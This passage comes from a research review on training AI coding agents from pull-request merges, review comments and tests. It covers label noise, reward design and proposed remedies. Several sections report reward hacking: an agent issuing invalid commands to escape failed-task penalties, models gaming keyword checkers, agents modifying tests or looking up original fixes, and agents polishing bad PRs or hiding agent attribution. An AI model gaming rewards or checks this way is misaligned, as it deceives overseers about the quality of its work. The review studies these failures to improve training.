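5. They removed PRs that changed more than five source files or failed certain format and length limits, and took at most 2,000 from any one repository.

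They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, in two stages. The first, called mid-training, used the cleaned PRs, and the second was SFT on 75,082 examples from existing collections of solved issues. These examples split each repair into finding the right files, finding the right part of a file and writing the patch. Some included irrelevant files that another model had picked by mistake, for which the correct answer was "no changes needed".

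The researchers tested the result on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in METR's study, and on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. They had excluded the benchmark's repositories from the PR data.

| Training | Lite, issues solved | Verified, issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Official instruction-tuned model, neither stage | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| Base model, SFT only | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| Conventionally prepared GitHub data, then SFT | 15.7% | 20.4% |
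| Cleaned Python PRs, then SFT | 22.3% | 27.8% |
| All cleaned PRs, then SFT | 24.3% | 30.6% |

The paper's headline gain of 12.3 points on Verified is the difference between the last row and the first. The third row is a better test of the cleaning, because it used almost the same amount of GitHub data but kept ordinary diffs and configuration files and left issues separate from PRs. That data raised the score by 2.8 points over SFT alone, while the cleaned PRs raised it by 13.0. In a test with only Python PRs, going back to ordinary diffs lowered the score by 3.4 points, and leaving out the linked issues lowered it by 2.1.

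Preparing the PRs well therefore mattered more than just having them. The method uses the merge decision only to filter PRs, then trains the model to reproduce the final diff. Zhu and colleagues compared edit formats and issue descriptions but didn't test the effect of including review comments, so their results don't show whether reviewers' discussion would have helped.

### Rewarding similarity to the merged patch

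Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used merged PRs for reinforcement learning (RL) at Meta. They collected 24 million merged PRs from 2015 to August 2024 and filtered them to about 11 million. For the RL stage, they selected PRs that fixed a bug described in a linked issue.

The model, Llama 3.3 70B, receives the issue and the full text of the files that the PR changed, along with some related files that needed no change. In earlier experiments without the extra files, models had learned to edit every file they received. The model then writes a patch, which earns a reward of −1 if its format is wrong. Otherwise, the reward is a similarity score from Python's standard library:

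similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both patches

The score runs from 0 to 1. Calculating it doesn't require running any code, so the method is usable for projects that are hard to build and test. For each issue, the model writes 16 patches, and training favors those that score above the group's average.

Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a patch identical to the merged one and 0 for any other correctly formatted patch. The average reward stayed near zero because there are many ways to write a fix and the model almost never reproduced the developer's. When every attempt in a group scores the same, the rewards provide no basis for reinforcing one over another. Training with the similarity score, which gives partial credit, produced better repairs.

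The reward can also be high for a wrong patch. If the merged fix is 100 characters long and contains "<=", an otherwise identical patch with "<" scores 2 × 99 / 199 = 0.995, even if adding the "=" was the purpose of the fix. A correct patch with a different structure could score below 0.5. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage equally good alternatives.

The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified when it generated 500 patches per issue and used tests to help choose one. When the researchers supplied the right files and allowed a single patch, it solved 34.8%, compared with 29.6% for an SFT model built from the same PRs. The original Llama model solved 5.4%, largely because only 12.2% of its answers had the correct format. The 5-point lead over SFT therefore better reflects what the reward added than the 29-point lead over the original model.

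### From similarity to tests

Later projects mostly reward code that works when run. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a 2025 survey, describes DeepSWE, which was trained with verified task completion as its only reward, and Qwen3-Coder, which was trained in 20,000 environments at once. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), another survey, finds that rewards from running code remain dominant, while those based on preferences are growing fastest. It advises against treating similarity as evidence of correctness.

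PRs still matter in this newer approach because they supply the tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) explains that task collections mined from GitHub pair an issue with the tests from the PR that resolved it. Their builders check that these tests fail on the old code and pass on the merged fix. This shows that an agent can earn the reward, but an incorrect patch may earn it too.

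Because the quality of such tests is doubtful, *SWE-RM* (2025) uses a reward model that scores an agent's work without running it. The paper reports that adding these scores sped up RL and improved the final results. A reward model can give a nearly correct attempt a higher score than one that is far off, whereas a pass-or-fail test gives all failed attempts the same score.

### Training a model to write review comments

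Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, applied similar methods to code review. Their system, CoRAL, learns from 176,616 review rounds in public GitHub projects. Each round contains the submitted code, a human comment and the revision made in response.

CoRAL's training has three steps:

1. SFT teaches CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, to write comments by imitating the human ones.
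2. The researchers build a reward that scores new comments.
3. RL trains the model to earn a higher score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT version. Without the penalty, the model might produce nonsense that happens to score well.

They tested two kinds of reward in separate models. The similarity reward compares the meaning of the generated comment with that of the human one. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer asks the author to move a declaration outside a loop, and a generated comment suggests initializing the variable before the "for" block. The two comments share few words but ask for the same change, so the generated one should score well.

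For the usefulness reward, a second model revises the code according to the generated comment. The closer that revision is to the one the author made, the higher the reward. A vague complaint that the code is too complex should earn little because it doesn't specify what to change.

| Training | Median BLEU |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 7.05 |
| SFT, then similarity reward | 7.68 |
| SFT, then usefulness reward, based on the second model's prediction error | 7.31 |
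| SFT, then usefulness reward, based on code overlap | 8.67 |

BLEU measures how closely a comment's wording matches the human comment, on a scale from 0 to 100. Surprisingly, the best usefulness reward led to comments closer to human wording than the reward that directly compared them with human comments. A comment probably has to name the specific change to help the second model, and the human reviewer often did this too.

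All four scores are low, although BLEU also penalizes good comments that are worded differently from the reference. The usefulness reward also gives low scores to some good comments, because if the model points out a real bug that the human reviewer missed, the author's revision won't contain the fix.

*Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026) criticizes the assumptions behind this kind of dataset, that every human comment is worth copying and that a small piece of code is enough context to write one. If a reviewer objected because of something elsewhere in the project, the training example leaves out the reason, and the model may learn to write fluent but generic remarks. Every example in CoRAL also contains a comment, so a model can't learn from them when a change needs no comment.

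Two 2026 papers describe alternatives. *Sphinx* trains AI reviewers with reinforcement learning, rewarding comments for covering items on a checklist derived from the code change. It warns that longer comments may get undeserved rewards because they cover more items. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* turns problems that human reviewers raised into executable tests, and a comment succeeds if it leads to code that passes them. This would give credit for any working fix, not only one resembling the author's. So far, the benchmark has used the tests to evaluate AI reviewers and only proposes them as a training reward.

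### Developers' replies to AI reviewers

Developers' replies to AI reviewers also provide a new kind of training data. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collected 31,073 comments that CodeRabbit left on specific lines of code, along with the developers' replies, from 239 projects between September 2023 and September 2025.

Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%, and the other 7.3% led to discussion among people. The reasons for rejection divide as follows:

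- 43.3% reported a problem that didn't exist
- 23.7% objected to a compromise that the developer had made on purpose, such as leaving error handling out of a prototype
- 18.3% conflicted with the developer's preferences
- 10.0% were outside the scope of the PR
- 4.7% were redundant

These reasons could be more useful for training than a rejection alone. The model should learn to read the code better from a false alarm and learn about the project's priorities from a deliberate compromise.

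The 56.3% covers only the CodeRabbit comments that developers replied to, though, which were 9.3% of the 332,693 comments in these projects. Someone who agrees can fix the code without replying, so the replies probably overrepresent disagreement. GPT-5.1 labeled all but 297 of the replies and was told to count a reply as a rejection unless it agreed with the comment or tagged another person, so a developer's question to CodeRabbit could count as a rejection.

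Lin and colleagues then tested whether a model could predict rejection before a developer saw the comment. Without specific training, GPT-5.1 had F1 scores of at most 24%. The best trained model, a small version of Qwen3 that read both the comment and the diff, reached 76%. Of the comments it flagged, 68% had been rejected, and it caught 87% of all rejected comments.

If 56.3% of the test comments were rejected, as in the full dataset, a program that predicted rejection every time would have an F1 score of 72%, only four points below the trained model's 76%. The trained model would predict rejection for 72 of every 100 comments, including 23 of the 44 that developers had accepted or discussed. Hiding those 72 comments would raise the useful share from 44% to 74%, but it would also hide about half the useful comments. Lin and colleagues picked the best of 40 setups on the same test set, which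 had only 297 comments, so the model might do somewhat worse on new data.

### A comment filter in use

Atlassian, which makes the code-hosting service Bitbucket, uses a filter of this kind in its AI reviewer. A large language model writes possible comments, and a much smaller model scores them by how likely the pull request's author is to act on them. The reviewer posts only comments that score above a threshold, which Atlassian chose through live experiments.

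The company trained the small model on more than 53,000 AI comments from its own repositories. Each label shows whether the author later changed the commented line. Even comments that nobody answers get a label, which avoids the main gap in the CodeRabbit data. But authors sometimes change a line for another reason, or fix the problem somewhere else.

Atlassian reports that authors changed the commented line after 40% to 45% of the posted comments, compared with about 45% for human comments. The rate had fallen from about 40% to 33% when the reviewer expanded from a few repositories to all of the company's own repositories. It recovered after Atlassian retrained the filter on about five times as many comments. A filter trained on what one group of developers acts on may therefore work less well for another group.

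The filter sees only the text of the comment, not the code. It can learn which kinds of comments developers usually act on, but it can't check whether a particular comment is true, so it might pass a well-phrased false alarm or reject an unusual but correct warning.

### Training agents on what users keep

Few published methods train coding agents on how people received their work. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so with 38,241 conversations between users and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They divided the conversations into about 152,000 segments, each starting with a user's request and ending when the agent said it had finished.

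Only 6% of the segments could be linked to a merge decision. For 4%, the researchers could also calculate code survival, which here means survival until the merge rather than after it:

survival = the segment's lines still in the final merged diff / all lines the segment added or changed

If a reviewer rewrites half of the agent's lines before merging, survival falls to 50%, but the pull request is still labeled a full success. Survival therefore captures some of the information in corrective commits.

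To use the unlabeled segments, Wang and colleagues wrote a rubric of 24 features, such as misunderstanding the request, testing too little or frustrating the user. They used OpenAI's o3 model to check every segment for these features, without giving it the outcome. They then trained a reward model, which they call a critic, to predict both the features and the outcome. The rubric describes conversations with users rather than reviews by maintainers.

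The paper concludes that survival is a better training label than merging. When comparing a successful segment with an unsuccessful one, the critic trained on survival ranked the successful one higher 69% of the time, compared with 58% for the critic trained on merges. Without the rubric, the figures were 65% and 64%. Each critic was also tested on the kind of success it was trained to predict, so the comparison doesn't establish which label is better.

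Wang and colleagues also used these signals to choose examples for SFT. The original model solved 233 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and after training on randomly chosen segments it solved 231. It solved 239 after training on segments the critic selected, a gain that could easily be chance, and 252 after training on segments whose code had survived completely. This is some evidence that the code people keep can help select training data, but the gain over the original model is less than four percentage points.

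### What companies say they train on

Companies disclose more about feedback from inside their editors than about feedback from PR reviews. Cursor's Tab model suggests a developer's next edit, and Cursor trains it on whether people accept or reject those suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so this feedback is far more plentiful than reviews.

Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on how users respond to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an updated version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

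Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail the task. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a similar problem with a bonus for making several edits at once, which taught the model to add trivial comments.

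GitHub first trained the model for Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature similar to Tab, on internal pull requests. The model did worse than one with no special training. It tended to avoid editing unfinished code and often suggested nothing. GitHub explains that PRs show the final state of a change but not the order of the edits, the abandoned attempts or the moments when the right choice is to leave the code alone. GitHub switched to recordings of volunteers editing code, and later added RL with another AI model as the judge.

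This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' results, because a merged PR is a reasonable example of how to resolve an issue even though it is poor evidence of what a developer will type next.

In a system card for the first Codex agent, OpenAI (2025) says it used RL to produce code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences", but doesn't say whether those preferences came from merge decisions, written reviews or paid raters.

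OpenAI has also trained a dedicated code reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this reviewer from the checks that score code during training. Those checks should catch as many errors as possible, even if that means more false alarms, but a reviewer that people use needs to avoid false alarms, or they will stop reading its comments.

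Inside OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The researchers say deployment provides outcome signals that offline grading can't. They describe using these signals to check the reviewer's performance, but don't say they train on them.

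## What missing and biased feedback does to training

The simplest way to train a coding agent on pull requests would be to give it a reward of 1 for each PR that was merged and 0 for each that was closed without merging. These labels are plentiful and require no manual labeling. Whether the agent would learn to write better code depends on how often the labels are wrong and even more on whether the errors follow a pattern it can learn.

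### How many closures were the agent's fault?

In the hand-coded sample from *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, agent failures caused between 126 (35.7%) and 243 (68.8%) of the 353 closures, depending on how many of the unexplained ones were the agent's fault. Training that scores every closed pull request as zero would also give the agent a zero in the remaining 110 to 227 cases, which had other causes, such as somebody else having already fixed the bug.

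These figures give a rough idea of how often projects close good code. The sample came from 6,179 merged and 3,620 rejected PRs. If all the merged code was good, and all the code closed for reasons other than its quality was good too, projects closed between 15% and 27% of the good PRs. The true share could be higher, because some of the merged code was bad, or lower, because a duplicate PR can also contain bugs. The maintainers in METR's study were stricter, accepting only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged.

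### Random errors weaken the lesson

Let a be the chance that a project closes good code, and b the chance that it merges bad code. Good code then earns an average reward of 1 − a and bad code earns b, so the gap between them is

gap = (1 − a) − b = 1 − a − b

With perfect labels, the gap is 1. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, it is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

Suppose training compares one good PR with one bad PR. The good one gets the better label 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6), and the bad one does 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.4). In the other 44% of cases, both get the same label and the comparison provides no training signal. Correct comparisons outnumber wrong ones six to one, so purely random errors slow learning but don't reverse it unless the two error rates, a and b, add up to more than 1.

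In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived the same quantity for reinforcement learning that compares a model's attempts at the same task. When they added random errors to the rewards in a Python coding task, the model improved when the gap was positive and got worse when it was negative.

One theory predicts that random errors only delay learning, but real training runs end before the model has caught up. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports experiments in which models scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With a gap of 0.3, they scored 16.0 when most errors rejected good code and 14.6 when most accepted bad code. Merging bad code therefore seems to harm training somewhat more than closing good code does.

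In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped the rewards for 30% of basic Python problems, which also gives a gap of 0.4. The trained model's score fell only about 2 points from 89. However, they flipped the rewards for all attempts at a problem together, and flipping just 10% of individual attempts lowered the best score by about 4 points in two runs. Individual errors are closer to what happens with PRs, where a maintainer's mistake usually affects one change. The experiment also redrew the errors each time the model returned to a problem, unlike wrong labels on PRs, which stay wrong.

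The values 0.2 and 0.4 are made up, but some evidence suggests that they are plausible. *Merged, Not Measured* re-ran 23 rejected performance fixes that had come with a measurement. Six delivered at least half of the claimed improvement, four delivered less, and 13 delivered none. Among the 30 merged fixes that the study re-ran, 18 achieved the claimed gain. Since projects merged 57% of all the fixes they decided on, 100 fixes would divide roughly like this:

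| | Delivered the gain | Didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 34 | 23 |
| Closed | 11 | 32 |

This gives a = 11/45 = 0.24, b = 23/55 = 0.42, and a gap of 0.34. According to the study, the merged and rejected fixes shouldn't be treated as one experiment, because they were chosen and judged by different rules. The estimate is therefore only a check that the example isn't far-fetched.

### Errors that an agent can learn to cause

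Maintainers' errors aren't purely random, because the same things tend to sway them each time. Suppose half of all PRs have a polished presentation, and maintainers merge them at these rates:

| | Plain | Polished | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good code | 65% | 95% | 80% |
| Bad code | 10% | 70% | 40% |

On average, a is still 0.2 and b is still 0.4, but polished bad code now gets a higher reward than unpolished good code. An agent that submits unpolished bad code can raise its reward by 0.55 by fixing the code or by 0.60 by polishing the presentation, and polishing is probably easier. Once the agent polishes everything, b is 0.70 and the difference in reward between good and bad code has shrunk to 0.25.

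In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of error on arithmetic problems by changing an accurate checker so that it also accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", it learned to write imitation code with an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's accuracy then fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. The checker can have a very low error rate at the start and still cause such a collapse, so testing it before training may not reveal the danger.

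No word guarantees that a maintainer will merge a PR, and the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. So weak influences on approval may do less damage when exploiting them means giving up correct work. But an agent can often add polish to both good and bad code, so it loses nothing by doing so.

Reward models have the same weakness. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The model being trained with it kept apologizing until the training run collapsed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that good average accuracy doesn't prevent this, because training steers a model towards the outputs that the reward model overrates.

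Some errors in feedback may be harmless or even useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows mathematically that giving mediocre outputs a low reward can speed up learning, because it keeps the model from getting stuck producing them. A maintainer who closes a nearly acceptable PR may therefore do little harm to training. The result does not suggest that it is similarly harmless to merge bad code that looks acceptable.

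### What sways a merge decision

The submitter's standing is probably one influence on whether a PR is merged. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) studied 349,156 PRs that changed files for setting up servers, networks and permissions. Projects merged 86.6% of Copilot's work when a developer submitted it and 70.3% when Copilot opened the PR itself. PRs openly attributed to an agent were 8.4 percentage points less likely to be merged than human PRs making the same type of change in the same repository.

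The developers may have checked the code before submitting it under their own names, so standing might not explain the whole gap in merge rates. Barrak and colleagues compared one narrow aspect of quality in 2,645 matched pairs and found that agent and human PRs introduced wasteful configuration patterns almost equally often (10.4% and 10.3%). Whatever causes the gap, rewarding an agent for merged PRs could teach it to leave out the marks that show it did the work.

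A PR's description may also influence whether it is accepted. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) found that saying what kind of feedback the author wants predicted acceptance better than any other part of the description. An agent could add such a sentence to every PR without improving the code. But *Merged, Not Measured* found little sign that style matters when comparing fixes by the same agent, since merged and rejected fixes had descriptions of similar length, with similar amounts of hype and numerical claims.

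The size and makeup of the change matter more consistently. In the same study, deleted lines made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, and the difference remained within individual agents and projects. This may partly reflect quality, since a fix that replaces code is often simpler than one that adds a new mechanism. An agent trained on merges could still learn to delete code just to make its changes look right.

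*Merged, Not Measured* and Russo both found that the project has a large influence too, so the same patch could receive a 1 in one project and a 0 in another. Comparing several attempts at the same task would cancel out a project's general leniency, but public records usually contain only one attempt per task.

### Predicting the outcome before any review

Pansuriya and colleagues tested how well models could use information available when a PR opened to predict whether it would merge. The inputs included the length of the title and description, the size of the change and the project's popularity. None of the inputs described what the code did.

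The best model had an F1 score of 0.958, but always guessing "merged" scored 0.957 because 91.8% of the PRs in this data were merged. The AUC of 0.676 is more informative. It means that, given one merged and one closed PR, the model ranked the merged one higher 67.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With equal numbers of agent and human PRs, the figure was 60.9%.

The outcome is therefore partly predictable before anyone has reviewed the code, but much less so than the F1 score suggests. Description length and title length were the strongest predictors. Length may partly reveal which agent wrote the PR, since Codex's descriptions of performance fixes have about 40 words while Copilot's and Devin's have 250 to 400. The researchers also allowed PRs from the same project in both the training and test data, so a model could learn which projects were lenient and use that in the test.

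A reward model trained on merge decisions could use these correlations to predict merges better than chance without learning anything about whether code works, even though the correlations don't show that maintainers merge PRs because of long descriptions. Training an agent against that model would then reward it for making its PRs look like merged ones.

### Selection

Developers choose which tasks and projects to use agents for, so merge records can be misleading even if every label is correct. Barrak and colleagues studied PRs that developers had submitted themselves but whose commits carried an agent's mark. Projects merged 87.4% of these, compared with 78.9% of human PRs. Within the same repositories, however, the merge rate was 4.0 percentage points lower for the agent PRs. Their overall rate was higher because people used agents in projects that merged a larger share of human PRs too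 (86.2%, compared with 75.6% elsewhere).

Bias from task selection is harder to correct. The dotnet/runtime maintainers, for example, did the work that needed judgment themselves. If other projects do the same, the records contain few agent attempts at such work, and a reward model has to extrapolate to score them. Codex users can also discard bad results before opening a PR, so some of the agent's worst work never receives a zero.

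### Missing reasons

Leaving unexplained closures out of the training data, instead of treating them all as failures, creates another bias. Nakashima and colleagues found no explanation for 82.6% of Codex's rejected PRs and 49.5% of Devin's. Suppose projects merged 80 and rejected 20 PRs from each agent. At those rates, dropping the unexplained rejections would leave about 3 rejections for Codex and 10 for Devin, so Codex would appear to have a merge rate of 96% and Devin 89%, when both were actually 80%.

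It would also remove PRs that maintainers closed because of a serious problem they didn't write down.

### Drift

If reviewers approve more readily over time, as Yu and colleagues found, b rises and the labels may become less informative. That depends on whether the approval rate for bad code rises faster than the rate for good code. If both rise by 10 percentage points, the gap between them stays the same.

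But the gap does shrink if reviewers stop reading some PRs and merge them anyway. Start again with a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, and suppose half of the PRs now merge unread:

- good code merges 90% of the time instead of 80%
- bad code merges 70% of the time instead of 40%
- the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.2

If half of the code is good, the overall merge rate rises from 60% to 80%. The agent's code hasn't changed, but the higher rate makes the agent seem to be improving, while the labels now provide only half as much training signal.

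*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a systematic shift in the state of the people giving feedback can affect the reward model and, through it, what the trained model produces. A company that trains on reviews by tired maintainers might therefore keep rewarding the kind of code that tired people approve.

Labels can also get worse even if reviewers stay equally careful, because a stronger agent's mistakes are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Nobody has measured whether maintainers also miss more of a stronger agent's mistakes.

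### Tests from merged changes can mislead too

Many training methods avoid merge labels by rewarding agents for passing tests, but these tests often come from merged PRs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from past changes in public and private repositories. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as possibly flawed. A review by agents under a researcher's supervision classed 200 of these tasks as broken. Five software engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

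Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions. Others checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks. OpenAI explains that developers write tests to check their own change, not every valid way of solving the problem.

The best models' pass rate on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a model only 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. The audit covered a benchmark, so the share of broken tasks in training data may differ.

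*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how agents can also get around good tests by looking up the original PR or modifying the tests. The researchers removed later commits from the project's history before training, but warn that as agents improve, they may still discover unanticipated shortcuts.

### Ways to improve the records

| Remedy | What it would help with | Main cost | Tested in training? |
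|---|---|---|---|
| A short reason for each closure | separating bad code from duplicates and experiments | a few seconds each, and some careless answers | no |
| An "unknown" label | not treating silence as failure | fewer negative examples, lost unevenly across agents | no, only recommended |
| Linking comments to the revisions that answered them | showing what was wrong and how to fix it | separating criticism from steering comments | for AI reviewers, but not for coding agents |
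| Later defects as delayed labels | finding bad code that reviewers merged | a long wait, and no information about closed PRs | no; the closest test used how much code survived until the merge |
| Paid, blind re-review of a sample | estimating a and b | many hours of skilled work | not with PRs; a similar correction worked in mathematics |

Maintainers could give a reason for closing a pull request with a single click, choosing from options such as "faulty", "duplicate", "no longer needed" and "not reviewed". The last option matters because it would let maintainers answer honestly when they hadn't read the code.

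The reasons for closing a PR are difficult to reconstruct afterwards. Annotators in the study by Ehsani and colleagues agreed only moderately at first on why projects had rejected PRs, and language models don't solve the problem. Barrak and colleagues used two models to classify closures, then corrected the results with a human audit. They estimated from the audit that 28.7% of unmerged human PRs had never been meant to merge (95% interval 14.5% to 42.9%), compared with 5.3% based on the main model's labels.

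Defects found later would add information that reviewers didn't have, but researchers would have to verify each one. Nachuma and Zibran chose not to use reverts as a main outcome because developers also revert code when they redesign or reorganize it.

Blind re-review deals most directly with bias, since the reviewers wouldn't know who submitted the code or what the project decided. With estimates of a and b, training could use a corrected reward:

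corrected reward = (original reward − b) / (1 − a − b)

If a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, a merged PR gets a reward of 1.5 and a closed one gets −1. Good code then averages 1 and bad code 0, as with perfect labels, but the individual rewards vary more.

Gupta and Joshi describe a related method from mathematics, in which a second checker re-examined about a tenth of the answers the main checker had rejected. The trained model scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without the correction. But such methods correct for average error rates, not for errors an agent can cause. In the polish example, the corrected reward would still be higher for polished bad code (0.75) than for plain good code (0.63).

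Occasional accurate feedback may not stop an agent from exploiting such a weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using an accurate checker at every tenth training step prevented early plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. Re-reviewing a small sample of PRs would therefore be more useful for detecting a problem than for fixing it. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how checking errors affect training on longer, multi-step agent tasks, so it's unclear how well any of these results apply to PRs.

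### Who would do the work?

Many open-source maintainers are unpaid, while much of the benefit of better training data would go to the companies that sell coding agents. Projects closed about 7,250 agent PRs in AIDev's detailed subset, and giving a reason for each would take about 40 hours in total at 20 seconds per closure. The projects that receive the most unwanted PRs would have to do the most work.

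Re-reviewing PRs takes far more work. Checking 200 merged and 200 closed PRs would be enough to estimate the share of bad code in each group to within about 7 percentage points, if the reviewers were always right. This would take 600 hours if two people each spent 45 minutes on every PR. Reviewers also disagree, and OpenAI had five engineers review each flagged task, for a total of 1,430 separate reviews.

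It would be fairer for the developer who started the agent to give the reason when withdrawing its PR, because that person knows whether the code was faulty or just no longer needed. Maintainers could give reasons if they wished. Companies that train on the records could pay for the re-reviews, but someone independent should choose the sample so that the companies couldn't select PRs that make their agents look good.
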